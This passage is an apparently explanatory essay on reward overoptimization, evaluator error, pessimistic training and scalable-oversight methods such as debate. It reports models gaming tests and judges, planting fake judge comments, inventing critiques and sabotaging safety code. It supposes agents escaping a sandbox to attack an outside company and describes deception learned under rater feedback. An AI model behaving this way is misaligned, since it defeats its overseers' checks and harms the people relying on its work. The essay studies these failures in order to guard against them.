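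Penalizing exploits during training did help. A language model examined 32 responses every five steps and proposed new penalties, and a second model applied them to every response. Quality then peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 at the end, although the learned reward was lower than before. This method relies on a model that can recognize a bad pattern once the policy has begun to produce it, and does not estimate uncertainty.

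The benchmark is an imperfect measure of these changes. The same language model proposed the penalties and rated the conversations, so Baldo and colleagues repeated the ratings with two others. All three gave declining scores without the penalties and better scores with them. But all three were language models rating conversations with simulated patients, so they may share an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If MindEval's judges have the same bias, a counsellor could have gained points by learning to flatter patients.

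### When the reward is a test or a rubric

All these experiments optimized a reward fitted to preferences. Baldo and colleagues describe a shift toward verifiable rewards, such as checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests. These rewards are now standard where available and permit much longer optimization. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria against which a language model checks each response.

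With a verifiable reward, the test suite serves as the evaluator. Training optimizes the test results directly, as in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, so there is no estimation error, and any gap between those results and R* is evaluator error.

Suppose a program has to identify leap years, and its tests cover 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes, though it is wrong about 1900. Repeating the two tests would not reveal the error, but adding tests for other years might, just as more data can help when a dataset is thin. The program is wrong about 3 years in every 400, so tests of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the error about 47 percent of the time. But if the person writing the tests also believes that 1900 was a leap year, their test for 1900 will reject a correct program. More tests from the same person would not fix this, because the problem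 is their mistaken belief rather than the size of the sample.

Rubrics behave similarly. A language model may apply a criterion inconsistently, and averaging several verdicts reduces that error but can't correct for a criterion that nobody wrote down. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and they cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating responses, even with a shared rubric. They see this as a reason to keep preference models, which can capture qualities that are hard to list.

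The shift therefore narrows the defenders' claim about "most overoptimization seen in practice." The claim might hold for reward models fitted to preferences but not for training as a whole, if more of that training now uses tests and rubrics. Penalties for sparse ratings don't help when there are no ratings. Limits on distance from the reference policy can still reduce the harm from a faulty test, but developers who use verifiable rewards value them partly because they allow long optimization.

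### The errors that studies can count

A study can record overoptimization only if its measure of quality detects the fall. Where the measure is a judge with a score J, the study sees

R_train − J = (R_train − R*) − (J − R*)

If the reward model and the judge overrate a response equally, their errors cancel when their scores are compared. If a response has a learned reward of 9, a judge's score of 8 and a true value of 3, the reward model appears to overrate it by 1 point but actually overrates it by 6.

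Any count of which error is more common is likely to understate evaluator error. Raters would reject most responses that come from estimation error if they saw them, so another judge is likely to reject them too. Responses that come from evaluator error have already fooled one set of judges and may well fool the next. Suppose a policy produces 100 bad responses, 30 from estimation error and 70 from evaluator error. If a benchmark detects 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, it counts 27 and 14. Estimation error then seems to cause about two-thirds of the failures, although it caused only 30 percent.

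The numbers are invented, and the argument does not show that evaluator error is more common. Studies also miss some estimation errors, especially when a reward model underrates an excellent response and the policy never learns to produce it. But the argument does limit what the defenders can conclude. They have good evidence that estimation error explains the large collapses that appear when a policy optimizes a preference model without restraint, because almost any judge can see those failures. The evidence is much weaker for the smaller declines that remain after ordinary precautions, and weakest where only an AI judge measures them.

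Answer keys reduce the problem, so Yu and colleagues' results deserve more weight than a win rate. But to measure how much each of the two errors contributes to the total, a study needs three scores for the same optimized responses: the learned reward, the verdict of the evaluators it was meant to predict, and a more reliable verdict. Baldo and colleagues had no psychologists' ratings of the optimized replies, and Yu and colleagues had no human ratings of the selected solutions. Wen and colleagues came closest, with both human verdicts and results from a fuller set of tests for the same programs.

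## Which error is the more dangerous

The critics could be right even if evaluator error is rare. An error that causes a tenth of the failures could still do most of the harm if each of those failures is worse or continues for longer before someone stops it. The invented numbers below show how a less frequent error can do more harm in total.

| Failure | How often it occurs | Responses before someone stops it | Occurrences | Harm each time | Total harm |
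|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with an obvious flaw | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Answer with a hidden flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Obviously wrong action that nobody can undo | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The critics are comparing the obvious flaw with the hidden one, which is a hundredth as frequent but does a hundred times as much harm because it goes on for so long. The irreversible action is harder to fit into their argument, because anyone would recognize it as wrong, but only after it had happened.

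### The critics' argument

The argument has four steps:

- People notice and correct the errors they can see.
- Training rewards the errors they cannot see, again and again.
- Errors of this hidden kind multiply as AI systems surpass their evaluators.
- Most of the expected harm therefore comes from hidden errors.

Wen and colleagues argue that visible errors are less harmful because people can reject an output they recognize as bad. One of their examples is a summarizer that scored highly on an automatic measure although its text was barely readable. They add that a reward model is easier to fool than people are, because the policy trains directly on the learned reward, while a trick that works on people has to generalize beyond that reward.

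The argument about repeated reward comes from *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue in which Eli Tyre questions the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre points out that feedback discourages the misrepresentations raters catch and encourages the ones they miss, so training can turn accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception. Suppose a policy makes 90 crude false claims and 10 subtle ones, and raters catch 90 percent of the crude claims but only 40 percent of the subtle ones. If training removes the claims they catch, 9 crude and 6 subtle ones remain. After another round at the same rates, the policy makes far fewer false claims than it did at first, but about 80 percent of those left are subtle.

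Tyre's main question is about point 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues there that raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best model of their answers has to predict the errors too. A perfect reward model would therefore give high scores to exactly the cases that mislead people. Eliminating estimation error leaves an accurate copy of R_human, and Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly maximized that reward would kill its operators.

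Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward should be catastrophic when it might only lose some value in some situations. Wentworth agrees that slight inaccuracy is harmless, but replies that a reward model has to be approximately right everywhere, and that human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations. In one of his mild, everyday examples, queues might take up 95 percent of a day at a theme park but only 30 percent of the visitor's memory of it, so a rating given afterwards overstates how enjoyable the day was. A strong optimizer would search for situations where the discrepancy is much larger.

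Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, explains in *What failure looks like* (2019) why the problem might grow. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, with the harder goals they stand in for, such as helping that person work out what is true. He expects that people will notice and improve faulty measures for a while, but that the systems will eventually become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and the corrections themselves will depend on more trial and error against easy measures. He suggests there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

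### Does training produce a maximizer of ratings?

Wentworth notes that point 20 describes what happens if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, which leaves open whether training produces such a system. He thinks it tends to, because pursuing the ratings earns more reward wherever they differ from real value during training. Tyre suspects that a system might first learn simpler rules, such as not hurting people, and keep them.

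Hard optimization of a flawed score is not always harmful either. A commenter on the dialogue, citing theorems proved with Drake Thomas, considers a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If extremely large true values are more common than extremely large errors, selecting ever more strongly for the score increases true value without limit. Another commenter objects that in typical failures the error is not independent of the true value. For example, the persuasiveness that earns a wrong proof a high score can also hide its flaws.

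Wentworth's most extreme scenarios also fit poorly with the idea of an error that evaluators cannot see. In one, a system locks its raters into mechanical suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button. Tyre objects that raters would severely punish this plan if it came up in a simulation. Wentworth answers that a system that understood its training could tell when the people in front of it were simulated, and behave well until they were real. But Tyre's objection still shows that evaluators can see this type of error. Raters shown the plan would give it a terrible score, so R_human is low and roughly correct. The recorded score is high because the system has taken control of the raters. Better judgment would not help them, since they already know what is wrong.

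### When people find out

Rejecting a bad output works if a person reviews it before it takes effect. This is usually the case for an essay or a proposed program. But an agent that sends messages, moves money or changes files may do damage before anyone reads the log, so even an obvious fault may be noticed too late.

Christiano describes a sudden catastrophe of this sort alongside his gradual one. Automated systems fail together during a war or some other shock. Each failure pushes more systems into conditions unlike their training, and people have no chance to recover. This resembles poor coverage on a large scale. He adds that fixing small failures promptly could leave society without medium-sized ones to serve as a warning.

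Part of his explanation, however, involves no error in the reward. A system that seeks influence would perform well in training because good performance gains it influence, and every rated response might deserve its high score. Additional ratings would then also be high, better evaluators would agree with them, and a penalty on uncertain rewards would have little effect.

Errors hidden from raters can also come to light later, which weakens the critics' case. A program that passed review may crash on its first leap day, and customers will report it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed the company's checks, but users complained within days. Hidden flaws therefore may not last for the ten million responses assumed in the table.

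This correction depends on someone tracing the harm to its source and using the finding to change the reward. That is fairly easy for a crash but hard for advice that slightly worsens thousands of people's decisions over several years. The correction also fails when the system can influence the evidence. Christiano's example is law enforcement that reduces reported crime by suppressing complaints, so later statistics look as good as the original evaluation. The critics' argument is strongest for harms that build up slowly and leave no independent record.

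### Evaluators with help

Evaluators may also improve along with the systems they judge. Tyre proposes an extreme case in which raters can read and understand everything the AI system knows. Wentworth answers that this might be enough to make ratings safe, though he would expect other difficulties, such as harmful consequences that the system never considered and so would not appear in its thoughts.

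Existing tools fall far short of this. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a method for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had previously scored 99.3 percent on a standard measure when detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it under certain conditions. On misleading outputs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF training, it did no better than chance. This result shows that success on planted deception may not carry over to deception that arises by itself, but it covers only one method from 2024 and does not show that evaluators must fall behind.

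Growing capability also makes estimation error worse. Tyre observes that powerful systems will create options nobody had imagined, and that the danger is a reward model that diverges from the truth where it has too little data. This describes poor coverage, although it comes from a discussion of biased raters. More ratings would help in new situations that people can judge correctly, but not in those that would confuse people too. A more capable system is likely to meet both kinds, so the expectation that evaluators will fall behind does not by itself show where most of the harm will be.

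### Caution about unprecedented actions

The most severe actions may be ones that no evaluator has ever rated. Pessimism has a natural role here, and its strongest theoretical result concerns such actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an ideal agent with many models of the world, each of which predicts the results of the agent's actions and the rewards that follow. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its total belief, perhaps 95 percent, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under whichever of these models is least favourable to that plan. A trusted mentor takes over when the agent estimates that the mentor could do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

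Consider something that has never happened, such as the agent deleting a hospital's records. One possible model matches the real world until the deletion and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this gloomy model in particular, because it makes the same predictions as the true one until the records are gone. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, the worst case for deletion is zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide. The guarantee is

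probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the gloomy model at the start. If w is one in a thousand, a β of 95 percent guarantees nothing, and a 99 percent guarantee needs a β of 99.999 percent.

This result does not require the rewards to be accurate. The agent would avoid the deletion even if raters mistakenly approved of it. The designers also don't have to describe the event in advance or be able to recognize it as a catastrophe at the time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet still be very unlikely to carry it out. The assumption that people won't cause a disaster by accident is weaker than the assumption that they will recognize one.

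The protection ends once an event has a precedent. Hiding error messages, as in the CUDA example, may already have happened many times, and each reward the agent receives afterwards is evidence against the model that predicts zero reward. The pessimistic agent would therefore not avoid the slow, repeated harms that most concern the critics. It is also as wary of unprecedented benefits as of unprecedented disasters, and it needs a model of the true world among its candidates.

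This result is also hard to use in defense of current research. Pessimistic RLHF methods lower the estimated reward of a response or limit its probability, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent is uncertain about the whole world and can consult a person. Cohen and Hutter also offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version of their agent.

### Why staying close to a base model may fail

A practical alternative is to keep the policy close to a reference policy that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the usual KL limit gives little protection in new situations, because the imitation is uncertain about what people would do there. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the data do not rule it out. The KL divergence from people's behaviour to the imitation's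 is only 0.001, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. If a policy copies the imitation exactly, the divergence from the policy to the imitation is zero, but the divergence from the policy to people's behaviour is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what people never do.

Their theorem extends this to an ideal predictor, which weights every computable explanation of its data, favoring shorter ones. Each explanation of how people behave has a variant in which they behave the same way until some unprecedented event, then pursue maximum reward. Past data fits both equally well. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets about a millionth of the original's weight. Reinforcement learning can then make the variant's behavior nearly certain with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. More training data barely helps, because there will still be simple events that have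 never happened.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral, which served as the reference policy and also played a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it for the positive tone of the student's replies. With a total KL limit of 20 per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 10, it did this less consistently. A language model judge preferred the reference policy's conversations 89 percent of the time against the agent with the limit of 20 and 85 percent of the time against the agent with the limit of 10.

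A KL limit of 10 allows training to take a behaviour that the reference policy shows in about one of every 22,000 conversations and make it appear in all of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data were repeatedly silent even that often, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. The experiment supports the idea that training can amplify simple behaviour that an imitation fails to rule out. However, it does not reproduce the full theorem, and anyone reading the conversation would notice the agent's repeated silence.

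They did not test the chi-squared penalty, which should do better here. In the earlier example, the penalty let a response become at most about 11 times as probable, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would stay below about one in 90,000. Still, a system that faced the relevant situation a million times could show the behaviour about 11 times, which may be too many if a single occurrence is enough to cause a disaster.

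Their own remedy is a cautious imitation, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 40, 10 and 0 percent, the cautious imitation gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. If the plausible models include the correct one, a policy within a given KL limit of this imitation is within the same limit of the people themselves and cannot do anything they would never do. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

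When Cohen and colleagues wrote, no one knew how to compute a good approximation. They thought an ensemble of models might serve, but were reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe was possible without a strong argument that it covered every relevant possibility. If all its members overlooked the same possibility, their agreement would give false assurance, as it would with reward models that share an error. Cohen and colleagues also accepted that preventing inhuman behaviour could prevent some superhuman achievements.

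### A recent study and a hypothetical attack

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in programming environments it used for production training. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to make tests report success without solving the problems, and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Because the researchers had made cheating easier to discover, the study is better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often it happens.

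Evaluators could have recognized the cheating if they had seen the code. It still counts as evaluator error, since bad work passed the tests, but the critics usually mean faults that people would miss. A faulty test is a more useful diagnosis, since a better test would have removed the reward for cheating. The sabotage is harder to classify because no test had rewarded it. Further training on chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. That looks like a failure of coverage, in which good ratings in one setting did not determine behaviour in another.

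The diagnosis changes when an agent can do damage outside a laboratory. Suppose AI agents are taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and some escape their isolated test environment and break into an outside company's servers to find out how the evaluation is scored. From Wentworth's argument, we would expect the agents to be interested in the scoring process, because training rewards the score.

Evaluators would almost certainly reject a plan to attack an outside company if they saw it, so people can recognize this error. The danger is that nobody looks until the attack is over. Weak containment would explain the harm better than either error in the learned reward, because effective isolation would stop the agents regardless of what they had learned to value.

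Such an attack would probably also be unlike anything raters had judged, and Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent would avoid such unfamiliar actions or leave them to a mentor. But a practical measure of unfamiliarity might miss the attack. Probing and breaking into systems is ordinary behaviour in a cybersecurity evaluation, so each step could look familiar even though the target was not.

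## What scalable oversight and better labels deliver

Even if evaluator error is the more dangerous kind, it would be a poor research target if nobody knew how to reduce it. Better evaluation has to meet the same standard as pessimism. It should bring R_human closer to R* by a useful amount, and the improvement should last while a policy trains against the new labels.

### Four ways to improve a verdict

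Developers can give evaluators more time and expertise, check answers against ground truth, supply AI-written critiques, or have AI systems debate in front of the evaluator. These methods could help evaluators catch the error in the earlier example of a persuasive proof that divides by a quantity that may be zero. An expert with an hour might work through every line. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, would reject the faulty step if someone translated the proof correctly into formal language. A critique could point raters to the division, leaving them one line to check instead of a page. In a debate, a second AI system would look for the faulty line because the system receives more reward when the evaluator rejects the proof.

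Time and expertise are the most direct remedy, but Casper and colleagues note that evaluators can miss serious errors even with no time limit. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person with limited attention can reach a reliable verdict. The person asks for details one at a time rather than reading the whole argument. They check each detail, reject the claim at the first failure and accept it once enough checks have passed.

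Adding checks makes false approvals rarer but false rejections more common. Suppose each check has at least a 20 percent chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. A false claim then passes 14 checks at most about 4 percent of the time. But if the person checking wrongly fails 2 percent of sound steps, a true claim passes all 14 only 75 percent of the time.

A guarantee of this kind would suit training very well, because it holds for every strategy the AI system might learn. But someone has to justify the 20 percent for each task. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this for a conference timetable, where the organizer checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. Justifying the figure for business advice or a research plan is much harder. In their experiments, language models filled both roles, and the answers that passed review were more accurate than the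 rest for only some pairs of models.

### Labels checked against ground truth

An answer key removes the evaluator's judgment from the label, and Rentschler and Roberts's experiment suggests that the key doesn't have to cover every prompt. But answer keys contain errors too. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on debate experiments in code, logic and mathematics, lists three datasets that the researchers abandoned because the answers were poor. One was APPS, the source of the programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study, so some of the approvals they counted as mistakes may have been correct.

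Critics can help find such errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran debates on a set of programming problems. The transcripts showed places where the tests did not match the written specification, and the researchers used these mismatches to build a corrected version of the dataset.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

The main experiment by Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic improves a weaker model's judgments of a stronger model's work. The stronger model wrote a solution, argued for it, and then acted as critic, stating whether it agreed with the solution and why. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge received the argument but no critique. Judges could see the full problem and solution, so the critic could not help by revealing hidden information. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and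 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning about grid patterns.

The measure was macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of answers deserving the verdict that it catches. If 70 percent of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 percent but a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100.

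| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked the work itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

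The last column covers only correct verdicts. Only the first three changes, all gains, are statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so the benefit ranges from about 7 to 16 points.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing approvals of wrong answers is the more valuable improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards it. The reduction is still modest compared with the 18 to 24 point rise in such approvals that Wen and colleagues measured after training, though their study used different tasks and human evaluators.

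Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims. If the critic says a program fails on a certain input, for instance, the judge should work through that input. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's claims. Because both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

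In the successful cases, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. Debate mostly let a weaker model adopt a stronger model's verdict after checking it, so the critic's accuracy limits the benefit. The critic was also the same model as the proposer, and its mistakes were mainly approvals of wrong answers, as one would expect if the two roles share blind spots. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so developers who only want better labels could use a single critique at lower cost.

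### Critiques and debate with human evaluators

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, cited by both Elasky and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticize, so it isn't obvious whether evaluation gets easier or harder as models grow. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that model-written critiques also helped people find bugs in code. In both studies, the critic models sometimes invented problems.

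Other kinds of help can make people worse at judging answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which AI-written explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. An explanation usually supports the answer, whereas a critique gives the evaluator a reason to doubt it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided argument. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic flight, read an exchange and chose again. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a single statement, which could be the false one, and answered the participant's questions.

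Only 92 of the study's 507 participants were in the main debate condition, one of five. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.61 percent (p = .028), or from 38 people before the debate to 53 after it. Nineteen changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. Their initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general topic.

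This is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled, but it doesn't show that the participants became reliable judges. With 92 people, a final score of 57.61 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 67 percent, which includes chance accuracy. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Raters who hear only from the system they are judging may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

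Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.43 percent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0). This result is not evidence for Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

Combining the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate improved accuracy a little. Majority votes were right 62.5 percent of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3 percent, compared with an average of about 59 percent for individuals in the three experiments that supplied the verdicts. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made them more confident but barely changed their accuracy.

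Results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, although this could be chance, and accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger models probably had most of the facts already, so the debates gave them less new information than they gave the human participants. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people and models would fare on questions equally hard for both.

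### Harder work and stronger systems

These studies used questions with short, definite answers. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested models on evaluating research designs, which is closer to the work that developers hope to automate. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers and added one flaw to each, such as letting test data leak into training. The typical edit changed 2 percent of a proposal of about 1,050 words. For each of 1,858 experiments, a model saw the two versions in both orders and had to pick the sounder one both times. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

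Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9 percent of the pairs, and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded on 43 percent. Models tended to favour a flawed design that was more specific, disclosed its procedure more openly or followed common practice. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write proposals with those features.

The figures need some adjustment in the models' favour. The researchers removed pairs that several models found easy, and they estimate from human checks that only 86 percent of the rest are valid. If all the invalid pairs counted against Opus 5, its success rate on the valid ones would be about 91 percent. But the task is easier than ordinary review, where reviewers have no sound version to compare with the flawed one.

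Many of the errors also depended on the order of the proposals. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of individual comparisons but in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs, so it must have changed its answer on about 46 percent of pairs and been wrong in both orders on about 11 percent. Opus 5 was wrong in both orders on between about 2 and 6 percent. Developers can detect a changed answer by asking in both orders, and can then pass the pair to a human expert or leave it out of the training data. Consistent errors are harder to find but seem far less common.

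Oversight also has to keep up as the evaluated systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and an adversary, both played by language models. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, and used these to estimate the overseer's chances against an adversary whose general ability is 400 points higher.

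| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80 percent chance each will all succeed only 51 percent of the time. Success generally fell as the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees widened. Debate's 51.7 percent success rate is close to no oversight, because a judge who guesses wins half the time, though it is much higher than the rates for the other games.

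Who benefited from greater ability depended on the type of oversight. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models wrote working sabotage more often, not because they hid it better. These were simplified games in which the adversary was prompted to misbehave, and the estimates depend on the fitted lines continuing. The results are a reason to expect oversight to get harder, but the percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

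### Training against the improved labels

The main objection to this evidence is that nearly all of it measures how well judges evaluate a fixed set of answers, whereas training changes the answers. Suppose two judges each approve 10 out of 100 wrong answers. The first judge's mistakes are random, while the second approves exactly the ten answers that claim an examiner has already verified them. Both judges get the same score on an accuracy test, but a policy trained against the second can learn to add that claim to every answer, and the judge will then approve them all.

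In an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories. The judge could read only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, so training the participants does not necessarily ruin a debate. But they measured the judge's accuracy rather than the quality of a policy's own answers, so the result does not settle whether those answers would improve.

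Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the more relevant test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdict serves as the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured the model being trained. As in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, any gap between the reward and correctness was essentially evaluator error. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results.

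When trained against the judge alone, the policy improved and then got worse while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic that earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed much more closely tied to correctness, and the policy's accuracy held near its peak.

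| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the solver.

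Success depended on details that a test of judging accuracy would not detect. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long criticism, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

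Adding critics that were not trained alongside the policy gave no better results than using the judge alone. This is a problem for the inexpensive option suggested by Elasky and colleagues' results, a single critique from an independent model. Such a critique can improve labels for a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training may learn to produce errors that an unchanging critic misses. The policy also exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, the usual format in RLHF, than when it saw one at a time.

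Rebuttals had no effect on Elasky and colleagues' labels, but they helped in training when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply kept the verdicts more accurate and raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge.

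The experiment provides stronger evidence about accuracy than about honesty. In one variant, a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction, apparently because the solver could win more easily with correct solutions. This is a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency learned in earlier training. Even in the normal debate version, the solver still took unjustified shortcuts late in training and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The accuracy figures cover only final answers, so a correct result reached by bad reasoning counts as a success. Kenton and colleagues have not tested debate training on tasks without an answer key, and they expect distinguishing persuasive arguments from sound ones to be much harder for AI judges on such tasks.

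## How to divide research effort

The best choice between working on oversight, better labels and pessimism depends on who is deciding. A developer with a labelling budget chooses between more ratings and better ones. A safety funder also has to consider what companies would pay for anyway, and a researcher has to consider which problems suit their skills. Oversight could be the best use of a funder's next dollar even when a small developer would do best to spend its whole budget on ordinary ratings.

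### Spending a labelling budget

Suppose, as an invented example, that the typical error of a learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is

10/√n + 0.05

where n is the number of comparisons. The first term is estimation error, and the second is evaluator error, which acts as a floor. The developer can either collect four times as many comparisons or improve its evaluators enough to halve the floor.

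| Comparisons so far | Total error | With four times the data | With the floor halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.035 |

Quadrupling the data halves the estimation error, so it helps as much as halving the error floor when the two errors are equal, which happens at 40,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, quadrupling the data removes more error. With a million, halving the floor removes five times as much.

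The table doesn't account for cost. Quadrupling 10,000 comparisons means buying 30,000 more, while quadrupling a million means buying 3 million more. Better verdicts also tend to cost more each. Suppose a developer starting from nothing can buy careful labels that halve the floor. If the budget would cover a million ordinary comparisons, careful labels give a lower total error as long as each costs less than about 12 times as much as an ordinary one. If the budget would cover only 10,000, that limit falls to about 1.6 times.

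A single error figure also hides rare, severe mistakes. An average error of 0.05 could mean that every score is wrong by 0.05, or that one in twenty is wrong by a full point. In the second case, the developer would do better to find out what the misscored responses have in common than to improve every label slightly.

The sum also leaves out the multiplier √C. Keeping the policy closer to the reference policy reduces the possible effect of both errors and requires no new labels.

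A developer has to know its own floor to use any of these figures, and it can't learn that from ordinary ratings. It can pay experts to recheck a random sample of rated responses. If ordinary evaluators get 5 percent of verdicts wrong and experts recheck 400, the estimated rate will usually fall between about 3 and 7 percent. The sample should include responses from both the trained policy and the reference policy, because training can make mistakes harder to catch. The experts may still make some of the same errors as the evaluators.

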